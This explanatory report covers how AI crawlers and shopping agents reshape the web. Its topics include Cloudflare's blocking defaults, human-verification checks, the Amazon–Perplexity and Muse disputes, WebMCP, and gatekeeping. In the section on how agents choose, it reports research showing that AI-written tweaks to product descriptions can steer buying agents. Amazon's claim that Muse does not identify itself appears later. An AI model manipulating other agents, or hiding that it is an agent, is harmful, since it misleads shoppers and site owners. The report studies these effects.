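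### Why Googlebot is hard to block

A magazine can block OpenAI's training crawler and stay in ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI uses a separate bot for each. Googlebot collects pages for both purposes in one visit. Blocking it keeps the magazine's reviews out of Google's models but risks removing them from Google's search results, which send publishers far more readers than any AI company does. The Next Web (2026) reported that this gives Google roughly twice the data access of rival AI firms. Publishers face the same problem on a smaller scale with Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot.

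Publishers object not only to AI training but also to Google's use of pages from its search index to write AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results. Cloudflare argues that this use sends publishers little or no traffic, but that they have to accept it because they can't realistically block the crawler. A magazine could keep its reviews out of every training set and still lose readers to a summary of them.

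According to PPC Land, Google began testing a control that lets website owners opt out of its AI summaries on 3 June 2026, the day Britain's competition regulator imposed its first binding rules on how Google treats publishers. The control covers a whole site at once. The rules' main obligations were due to take legal force on 3 December, with control over individual pages to follow in March 2027.

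### The September deadline

On 1 July, Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for every new site joining its network from 15 September. "Agents" included bots that fetch a page for a chatbot as well as those that control a browser. Search crawlers would still be allowed. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page.

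Under a second, far more drastic change, Cloudflare would apply its strictest relevant rule to any crawler with several purposes. If the magazine had chosen to block training, Cloudflare would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, and the magazine could disappear from search results. The change also applied to owners who had turned on the older "Block AI bots" setting, perhaps without thinking of Google.

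Owners could opt out before the deadline. Cloudflare also planned to move existing free customers to the new defaults if they hadn't changed their settings by then, according to Search Engine Journal. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* quotes the company as hoping the plan would encourage operators to separate their search crawlers from their other crawlers.

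Some website owners were already nervous. On 4 August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal claim that blocking training bots had stopped Google from indexing sites. According to Cloudflare, its blocks did not yet apply to Googlebot.

Cloudflare softened the plan on 21 August. Lee wrote that the company would ask new customers whether they made money from pages with advertisements. Those who said yes would start with training disallowed, and everyone else would start with no blocks. A crawler that combined search and training could keep its access if its operator respected no-training requests, let sites opt out of AI summaries, reported which pages it had made available for training, and showed publicly that refusing training didn't hurt a site's search results.

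On 15 September itself, Cloudflare dropped the planned block on Googlebot. It added a setting called Disallow AI Training, which blocks crawlers that only collect training material and asks the mixed ones, through robots.txt, to use the page for search alone. The terms had changed a good deal since July:

| Situation | Plan announced on 1 July | Terms by 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| New site with advertisements | Block training crawlers and agents on those pages | Disallow training, if the owner reports earning money from advertisements |
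| New site without advertisements | No default blocks on training or agents | No default blocks |
| Existing site that blocks training | Block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot as well | Ask those three not to train, and let them in for search |
| Owner who now chooses the full block | – | Shut those three out, search included |

Owners who remember the old settings could misread the last row. "Block" used to let Googlebot through, but choosing it today removes a site from Google.

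It isn't clear what became of the July plan to block agents by default on pages with ads. Lee's August post describes the new starting point for ad-funded sites without mentioning agents. Owners can still choose to block agents on those pages, and since November they have been able to set this separately for the best-known personal agents.

Cloudflare gave up a good deal in its compromise with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) presents as a shared model. The three companies still send one crawler for both jobs, which the deadline was supposed to change, and Cloudflare still hands over the page. Whether the page then ends up in a training set depends on the company keeping its word.

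Google and Apple already honour sites' requests not to train AI on their content, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026). Rijo reported that Microsoft doesn't yet read the new rule and aims to start in early 2027, but Cloudflare lets Bingbot through as an "Accountable" crawler. PPC Land noted in August that no major operator offered the page-by-page reporting Cloudflare was asking for. A magazine that disallows training today therefore has little way to check whether Google and Apple comply, or whether Microsoft does once it adopts the rule.

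## What does the change mean for people who use the web?

Suppose the guest needs a suitcase for her trip and wants to spend no more than $120. If she shops for herself, she opens four shops' sites, closes their cookie notices, ticks a box on one to confirm that she is human, and reads reviews until she decides, which takes 20 minutes. If she sends an agent, she spends two minutes typing a sentence and later checking its choice.

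As bot traffic grows, sites increasingly ask visitors for evidence that they aren't bots, and people who send an AI agent instead depend on which sites let it in and what those sites show it.

### More checks for people who browse

Cloudflare served 2.14 billion human-verification checks a day in 2023, 3 billion in 2024 and 5.35 billion in 2025, according to *The most-seen UI on the Internet* by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore. By the time it was published on 27 February 2026, the number had reached 7.67 billion a day, a little under one for every person on Earth. The count includes Turnstile, a small box that often sits in a login form, and full-page checks that appear before a site loads.

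Many of those checks go to bots, which they are meant to stop. Cloudflare attributes the increase to more bot attacks and to customers spending more on security. It doesn't say how many checks reach people, so the 3.6-fold rise since 2023 doesn't show how many more a typical person sees.

Each check is also much quicker than it used to be. When Cloudflare launched Turnstile in 2022, it said the system cut the average time from 32 seconds to one, according to Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare releases alternative to CAPTCHAs*. The article also repeated an estimate that people worldwide wasted a total of 500 years a day on CAPTCHAs, the older puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights or type distorted letters. At one second each, 7.67 billion checks a day would take a total of 243 years, even if people received all of them. Most people therefore probably lose little time, though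 some get stuck and take longer than the average.

### Who gets stuck

Before redesigning the checks, Bacevicius and colleagues reviewed every error message. Some were too technical, such as one about a page "accidentally cached by an intermediary", while others read only "Timed out". Some text was 10 pixels high. In tests, red error screens made people feel that they had failed, and some gave up on problems that a second attempt would have solved. The tests involved eight people in eight countries, which is enough to find confusing messages but too few to measure how many visitors can't get past them.

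The team planned to track how many checks visitors complete and how many they abandon, but gave no figures for either. Abandonment figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because a bot that gives up looks much like a person who does. The Bamberg study can't show how often people complete or abandon checks, since it used only bots.

Judging by how bot detection works, people who share a network address or block scripts probably have the most trouble. A VPN, a service that hides a user's network address, sends many customers' traffic through the same few addresses. If one customer attacks an online shop, the others may look suspicious too. People on a university or mobile network can also share an address. Some privacy tools block scripts that a check may need to run.

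A bot detector trained mostly on people who use a mouse could mistake people who use assistive technology for bots. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. Cloudflare's redesign took account of screen readers and keyboard users, which should make a check easier for these users to complete, but it doesn't make them less likely to get one.

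A low overall error rate could hide this. As an invented example, suppose a shop has 10,000 human visitors, 500 of whom use a VPN. If it wrongly blocks 2% of the VPN users and 0.1% of everyone else, it turns away about 20 people, or 0.2% of visitors. About half of those turned away are VPN users, who make up only 5% of visitors. A shop owner who saw only the 0.2% would have little reason to look further.

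### Watching people instead of testing them

Sites can interrupt visitors less by observing them in the background, as Cloudflare's Precursor does by recording pointer movements and the timing of key presses. In August, Lee and Elmore released a public demonstration that shows people how part of the system would assess their own cursor, including whether it speeds up and corrects its course. Visitors to a site that uses this method may never see a check, but the site collects more information about how they behave.

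Cloudflare has also questioned whether being human is the right test. It points out that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that owners mostly care whether a visitor is attacking or overloading the site. That seems right, but to judge visitors' behaviour, a site needs a record of it, which it can get by watching the visit closely or making visitors log in.

If sites can't find a better way to manage automated visitors, Cloudflare expects some to require "an account to see any content" and free articles without a login to disappear, according to PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*. This forecast comes from a company that is developing an alternative, and it doesn't measure how many sites already require logins. But a magazine that can't tell readers from scrapers does have a reason to require them. If shops did the same, the guest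 might need an account with each of the four just to compare suitcases.

### How much time does an agent save?

The answer depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the experiment by Steiner and colleagues, agents using ordinary web pages completed 57% of their shopping tasks. If the guest's agent had the same success rate and she took over whenever it failed, she would spend two minutes on the agent for every purchase and another 20 minutes shopping herself in 43% of cases. That averages about 11 minutes per purchase, roughly half the time it takes her to shop alone. Newer agents probably fail less often.

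The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. She will notice if the agent returns without a suitcase, but she may not if it returns with a $110 suitcase when an equally good one costs $85, because she has only seen the one it chose.

### How agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this by sending agents built on several companies' models to a mock online shop. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices.

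Agents preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, though these affected some models' choices far more than others'. All the models favoured products in the top row, but the preferred column varied by model. A "sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, while an endorsement from the shop made them more likely to. A shop could therefore lose advertising income as agents become common, then recover some of it by selling endorsements, if these continued to influence agents.

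The researchers also used another AI model to make small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents. They found that this could greatly increase the product's share of sales, even though the product itself was no better. Companies already have a reason to try this. Cloudflare promotes "Agent Engine Optimization", which measures how visible a brand is to AI agents, and warns that companies agents can't find are "effectively offline" for customers who rely on them.

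*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers negotiated with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. The customers' agents also chose less well when they had more options, so an agent that looks at 300 hotels won't necessarily find a better one than an agent that looks at ten.

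People also favour whatever is at the top of a page and respond to advertising, but their habits vary from person to person. If a million shoppers use agents built on the same model, those agents may all prefer the second column, and a seller who discovers this can exploit it across all of them. Both experiments used models from 2025 in artificial markets, so the particular biases may have changed since then.

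The guest can partly protect herself by giving the agent precise instructions. "Find a suitcase under $120 that fits in an overhead locker and weighs less than three kilos" leaves less to the agent's preferences than "find me a good suitcase". She can also ask for three options with links and open them herself, though that uses up some of the time she saved.

### Do sites show agents something different?

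In some respects, people and AI agents already use separate webs. Sites that use Cloudflare's Markdown service send agents a plain version of a page, which should contain the same information as the one people see. Other sites refuse agents. In September 2026, people who sent Muse, Meta's AI assistant, to shop on Amazon got a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated the site's conditions, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

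Personalisation can also create differences. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so customers get suggestions that ignore their past purchases. The guest might miss a suitcase that matches the one she already owns, though she might also be glad to avoid suggestions that Amazon chose for its own reasons.

Shops could charge agents a different price, but it is not clear that any do. A shop could add 5% to a $120 suitcase for agents it recognises, and the shopper would see only that her agent had found one for $126. It could also offer agents a discount, because an agent can compare hundreds of shops and is more likely to switch to a cheaper one. A site that uses Cloudflare's planned tool for spoiling scraped data might also show an agent a fake price by mistake.

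To detect price discrimination, a researcher would need to look up the same suitcase at the same moment from the same city, once as a person and once as an agent, and repeat the test many times. Shops already change prices by time, place and customer, so one $6 difference wouldn't prove discrimination. To check a single purchase, the guest can open the page herself before paying.

### What an agent's name reveals

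An agent can give a guest shopper some privacy. If the agent runs on its operator's servers, the shop doesn't see her network address or browser fingerprint, and the operator's signature doesn't identify her. Cloudflare treats this anonymity as a problem in its November paper.

A lasting name for the agent removes much of that privacy. Suppose she reserves a cloudflare.pay handle and her agent shows it to a luggage shop, a pharmacy and a divorce lawyer's booking page. If these businesses share their records, or sell them to the same data broker, the handle links all three visits. Unlike cookies, which people can delete, the handle is meant to be permanent.

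A pseudonymous handle hides the guest's identity only until she has the suitcase delivered. The luggage shop then knows which name and address belong to the handle, and anyone the shop tells can link them to her earlier visits. Giving each agent its own name under the handle doesn't help much, because every name includes the handle.

Payments can create the same kind of link. Base, the blockchain that x402 payments often use, has a public ledger. If her wallet always pays from one address, anyone who connects that address to her can look up its other payments.

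Anonymous tokens, such as those from Privacy Pass and PACT, don't use a lasting identifier, so they work well for reading pages and comparing prices. They can't hide a user from a shop that needs her card and address, but they don't give the shop and a pharmacy a shared identifier for matching their records.

None of these methods hides her errands from the company that runs the agent. The company may see the suitcase, the pharmacy and the lawyer, and also her reasons if she gave them in her instructions. Most people could lose more privacy to that company than to any shop.

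### Can a shop refuse a customer's agent?

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, according to the legal site Mondaq. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon said this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The customers had clearly given Comet permission to use their accounts, but the dispute was over whether Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission.

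Amazon argued that it did, and complained that Comet hid that an agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform could shut out another company even when users had shared their passwords with that company.

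Perplexity called Amazon's reading an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress wrote to stop break-ins. It also told the court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it stands to gain from keeping others out, whether or not it has the right to.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

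The ruling depended on how Comet works. The opinion, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes it, describes roughly these steps:

1. The guest asks the assistant to find a suitcase on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. Her own browser carries them out and sends the requests to Amazon.

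The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The assistant can't be breaking the law either, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said the conclusion was legally and technically right.

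The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA, which carries criminal penalties, might expose customers to prosecution for using an agent. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Amazon had also argued that Comet might not find customers the best product or price. The court considered this evidence of harm weak and abstract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the injunction "would impair consumer choice". The experiments on agents' choices give Amazon's concern some support, but they don't show that shoppers would choose better on Amazon's own pages, which also contain sponsored products.

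On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal site FindLaw. Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

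The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far. It did not give customers a right to send agents to Amazon. Amazon can still try to detect and block Comet, and the judges noted that it could regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that statement was about how Comet connects to Amazon, the inconsistency could undermine the facts on which the ruling rests.

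### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed that complaint. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

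The August ruling may not help Meta much, because Muse runs on Meta's servers. Cooley notes that a company whose servers connect directly to a website could still be liable under the CFAA. The guest would give Comet and Muse the same instruction and get the same suitcase, but the law might treat her as the visitor when she uses Comet and Meta as the visitor when she uses Muse.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that lists restaurants and takes a cut of each order, but it fits less well when a customer has software shop through her own Amazon account, which is closer to using a browser. Muse resembles both a delivery app and a browser, since Meta runs it and customers direct it. An agent may also be the most practical way to shop for someone who can't easily use a mouse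 or read a crowded page.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Shops that want agents' business, such as those on Shopify, are moving to let them in. Bishop, in *Amazon's fight with Meta* (2026), asks whether shoppers want agents at all. Amazon loses little by blocking agents if few shoppers want them. But if many do, a shopper's agent will buy her suitcase from a shop that lets it in, and she may never learn that Amazon had a cheaper one.

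Customers who send an agent anyway take on some risk. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, writes there that Amazon might have claims against users if Perplexity isn't liable. Amazon would have little reason to sue someone over a suitcase, but it could easily close her account. Goldman also worries that if every site can set binding rules about agents, people will unknowingly break some of them, because hardly anyone checks a shop's terms before visiting.

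## Is the web splitting into one for people and one for agents?

Agents and people still mostly use the same sites at the same addresses, so the web isn't literally splitting in two. The clearest division so far is in access, because many sites now allow some kinds of software and block others.

### What would count as a split

Suppose the hotel sends a guest's agent a plain-text copy of its cancellation terms. The format differs from the page she would see, but the content is the same. If the agent could also get a $160 rate that the guest can't find, the content would differ too. The hotel might instead refuse the agent or charge it to read. Each of these could happen without the others:

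| What differs | In use | Announced or on trial | Only predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Markdown pages, llms.txt, APIs | WebMCP | Sites with no usable version for people |
| Content | Amazon pages without personal suggestions | Cloudflare's false pages for scrapers | Functions that only agents can reach |
| Rules of entry | Blocks on training crawlers and some agents | Anonymous references from other sites | Logins for nearly all content |
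| Payment | Bulk licences, x402 for data and APIs | Cloudflare's wallets | Agents paying for most of what they read |

Serving people and agents different formats does little by itself to divide the web. Many sites already send English to one visitor and German to another from the same address, depending on their browser settings, and people still regard this as one web.

Different content for people and agents would matter more, but there are few examples. Whitnah, on IBM's panel, expects publishers to put more premium content for human readers behind paywalls as advertising income falls. But subscribers may well want their agents to read what they have paid for.

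Websites' rules of entry already differ a good deal for people and agents. Mike Masnick warned in Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) that blocking AI could break much else, and that people who had spent decades defending open access were cheering it on. The blocks also affect people who want an agent's help. *Open web vs AI*, by Hidde, describes a session at the web standards body W3C where several attendees made that point in reply to publishers' complaints.

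Sites are sorting software by its owner and purpose, which produces many levels of access rather than a simple split between people and machines. Googlebot gets into nearly every site, training crawlers get into fewer, and an assistant in a user's own browser may pass for the user.

Payment is the least developed part of a separate web for agents. Cloudflare says sites on its network send bots more than a billion "Payment Required" replies a day, which "too often go unheard". x402 handled 169 million payments in its first year, or about 463,000 a day. That is roughly one payment for every 2,000 replies, though the two figures cover different sites and periods. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, the media writer Ingram sees "virtually no chance" that AI companies will adopt this kind of payment en masse. They do pay some publishers through ordinary contracts, which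 don't require agents to make payments themselves. Cloudflare counts more than 50 such agreements since 2023.

### The case for two webs

The case for a split is that agents don't need page layouts and can pay per item, as Stephanie Cohen says in Roberts, and that they don't click on advertisements. Companies have also built or announced most of what a separate web would need, including Microsoft's search service for agents, Cloudflare's browser and several ways to pay.

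An unsigned blog post from June, *There Is Now One Web for People and Another for Agents* (2026), claims most directly that the web is dividing into a browsing layer for people and a "grounding layer" that supplies software with evidence. A person searches, looks through the results and chooses a page, while an agent may search repeatedly during one task. Each extra step takes time and uses tokens, so the agent needs short passages with clear sources.

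Cloudflare also thinks payments could support sites that advertising never did. Its example is an unprofitable recipe site that charges agents a fraction of a cent per fetch.

But the June post ends by advising companies to build for both audiences, which describes one site with two interfaces. A search service for agents isn't a separate web either. Search engines have kept machine-readable indexes of human pages for decades, and those indexes would be useless if the pages disappeared.

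### Why agents keep using people's pages

In 2025, many people bet that agents would skip the browser and use sites through APIs and MCP servers. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, thinks there are unlikely ever to be as many MCP servers as websites. Browsers already handle logins, keep one site's data away from another's and confirm which site the user has reached. They also let a person step in. All the major AI platforms now offer a browser or a way to operate one.

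The HUMAN Security figures that Le Hegaret cites support the same conclusion. In June 2026, nearly two-thirds of the agent traffic HUMAN observed came from two browsers that people also use by hand, Perplexity's Comet (47.6%) and OpenAI's Atlas (16.5%). But HUMAN's count would leave out an agent that got everything from a search index.

Agents have also become better at using ordinary web pages. In a passage from MIT Technology Review posted on the discussion site Drudge Retort (Corky, 2026), Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick said people thought they had to build a bridge to agents, but the agents "were able to cross the bridge already".

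Shared pages also help the guest. She can compare rooms, hand the booking to an assistant and check the result before paying. WebMCP still lets her do this, since its tools work inside the page she has open and use her login. If the agent booked through a system she couldn't open, she would have to trust its report of what it did.

A second version also costs money to maintain and can stop matching the first. Suppose the hotel's page changes the cancellation deadline from 48 hours before arrival to 72, but the hotel forgets to update the text it gives agents. The guest's agent tells her she has until 48 hours before arrival. She cancels 60 hours before and loses $180. The hotel can prevent this by generating both versions from one database, which is easy for prices but harder for terms that someone typed directly into a page.

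### The argument over WebMCP

WebMCP is the most important test of whether agent tools will divide the web, because it lets a page offer agents functions that human visitors can't see.

Apple's Safari team opposed WebMCP in June. The team compared an agent to assistive technology such as a screen reader, in a statement that *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes with approval. On this view, an agent should operate the site as the user would. If the restaurant's date picker confuses the agent, the developer should fix the date picker, which would also help a blind customer. The team also doubted that a second description of the site, written for agents, would be reliable. It cited the specification's own warning that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior" (quoted in Hidde, *Agents and closing gaps with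 existing semantics*).

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, has been discussing WebMCP since June. The record of its review, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), shows that members disagree. Marcos Caceres, a TAG member who also contributed to the Safari team's position, said in July, "We don't want to segment the web into multiple parts like this." Christian Liebel, another member, liked the proposal and thought its design would suit developers.

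Supporters of WebMCP answered that better HTML isn't enough. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify stores, listed tools for searching a shop's policies and choosing a product variant, and saw no practical way to create an HTML element for every such action. Idan Levin, another supporter, cited a benchmark by his own company in which agents that worked from the page's structure used about five to ten times as many tokens as those using WebMCP and took four to five times as long.

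Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, reported that during Chrome's trial, pages had registered tools about 172 million times through scripts and about 20,000 times through labelled HTML forms, a ratio of about 8,600 to 1. Scripted tools can fall out of sync with the page. As Osman points out, this can't happen with a tool made from a form, because the browser builds it from the form's own controls. But the figures count registrations, so a few large platforms could account for most of them, and they don't show how often agents used the tools.

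In interim comments published on 26 October, the TAG accepted that WebMCP addresses real problems but warned that it could unintentionally create a "web for agents", made up of sites that people could no longer operate in the usual ways. The group had not reached a consensus and planned to continue its review.

Shopping through agents could both help and harm disabled users. Osman reports that Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader, has said a voice assistant is almost the only way she has been able to shop for clothes independently. But if shops rely on such assistants and neglect their pages, blind customers who don't want to use an agent will be worse off. Using the same labels for screen readers and agents also has problems. Matthew Atkinson told the TAG that some developers were already filling labels meant for screen readers with text for agents.

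### Earlier attempts at a second web

From 1999, mobile phones could open pages written for WAP, a system that showed short screens of text instead of ordinary web pages. Phones had tiny displays and slow connections, so companies that wanted mobile visitors had to write a second version of their sites. Later phones could show ordinary pages, though badly, and many companies built separate mobile sites with their own web addresses. The mobile and desktop versions could come to differ, as with the hotel's cancellation terms. In 2010 the designer Ethan Marcotte described responsive design, in which one page rearranges itself to fit the screen, and it gradually replaced most separate mobile sites.

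Agents' special formats may not fade as agents improve, although that history suggests they will. Better phone screens removed the reason for a second version of a site because people with phones still wanted to see the hotel's photographs. A better AI model still has no use for the layout code and still costs money to run.

AMP, which Google announced in 2015, was a restricted kind of web page that loaded quickly on phones. For years, only AMP pages could appear in the prominent row of news stories at the top of Google's mobile results, so many publishers maintained AMP copies of their articles. After Google dropped the requirement in 2021, a number of publishers abandoned the format. Sites could abandon agent interfaces too if they adopt them only to please a powerful company. But AMP served the same readers as the ordinary page, whereas an agent tool that brings bookings to a restaurant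 would be worth keeping even if no search engine rewarded it.

Some machine-readable formats have lasted. RSS, a feed that lists a site's new articles, dates from 1999. It lost many users after Google closed its feed reader in 2013, but podcasts still depend on it. Publishing software usually generates the feed from the same database as the pages, so the feed takes little work to maintain and stays accurate. Public APIs have also survived alongside websites, although an owner can quickly start charging for one, as Twitter and Reddit did in 2023.

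RSS and APIs are probably the best precedent for Markdown pages and booking tools, since neither replaced web pages. They are a weaker precedent for how sites make money, because a feed sends readers to the site and an agent may not.

The Semantic Web came closest to today's proposals. In a 2001 Scientific American article, James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, imagined software agents arranging a mother's medical appointments around her children's schedules. Site owners would have to label their data so that software could interpret it, and few had a reason to do this for agents that didn't exist. A smaller version succeeded after 2011, when Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced Schema.org. It is a shared set of labels that site owners put inside ordinary pages and that search engines use in their results.

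ForkLog's *The Economist charts the rise of an agentic AI web* (2025) reports the argument that AI agents could now fulfil Berners-Lee's vision. Unlike the agents of 2001, which needed labels, today's agents can understand ordinary text, so site owners have less need to label everything and perhaps less need to build a second web.

### Who would control an agent web?

A web that agents can use needs ways to find sites, recognise visitors and take payments. Cloudflare warns that "a handful of stacks", each a set of connected services run by one company, could own all three, and everybody else would have to go through them. If the hotel could get bookings from agents only through one company's search, login and wallet, that company could set the fee.

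Cloudflare responds that its tools use open standards, including MCP, x402 and Web Bot Auth, which anyone can implement. It announced PACT, the system for anonymous references, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Site owners can choose other identity and payment providers, and Cloudflare says it has "no privileged path" that its customers lack.

Open standards didn't prevent gatekeepers in email. Anyone can run a mail server, but Google and Microsoft decide which messages reach their users' inboxes, and small operators often struggle to get past the filters. Cloudflare's power would likewise come from its position in front of so many sites, by its own count more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites.

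If an agent compares ten hotels' websites and each has a one-in-five chance of using Cloudflare, the chance that at least one does is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). A hotel that dislikes Cloudflare's rules can switch to a rival such as Akamai or Amazon. The agent's developer can't avoid Cloudflare that way, because the agent has to visit the hotels' sites whichever provider they use.

Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objects that Cloudflare alone maintains the list of AI bots its customers can block, and asks what would happen to a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners. Balázs Nemethi, writing for Agent Community, agrees that signed requests are a sound idea but argues that Cloudflare's version makes the company the arbiter, which he says is good for its business but bad for an open system. Bright Data, which sells web data and loses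 money when sites block scrapers, accuses Cloudflare in *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* of trying to become a "toll booth" for public information.

Cloudflare's own browser service appeared in its new category of signed agents on the day the company announced the first outside members, according to Lee. This is a mild conflict of interest so far, since the service also gets the lowest possible bot score. On control of the lists, Cloudflare has proposed registries of agents that anyone could write and any site could import. This would answer much of Nemethi's objection if site owners used other people's registries, but most would probably keep the default settings that Cloudflare chooses.

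Cloudflare's power also has limits. By its count, Google sends sites about 88% of their referral traffic, and in September Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot from sites that refuse AI training. Site owners decide which bots to block, and many let bots in.

The companies that make agents could become gatekeepers as well. Cloudflare argues that if everyone uses the same few agents, the internet will be a walled garden however open the websites are. That concentration may already exist. In the June figures that Le Hegaret cites, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 92% of the agent traffic HUMAN observed. Meta has since launched Muse, which adds a competitor but also another very large company. Battelle (2026) argues in *Get An Agent Who Works For You* that assistants from the big consumer platforms work for the platforms, which make money by turning people's attention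 and purchases into advertising products. A hotel could welcome every agent and still get no bookings if the popular agents preferred hotels that paid the agents' makers.

*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues for a new layer of internet architecture that protects people's ability to act for themselves, and calls for the groups that govern the internet and AI to work on it together. Regulators have started with older gatekeepers. In June, Britain's competition authority imposed rules on how Google treats publishers, but those rules don't apply to Cloudflare or to the companies whose agents would make choices for people, such as which hotel to book.
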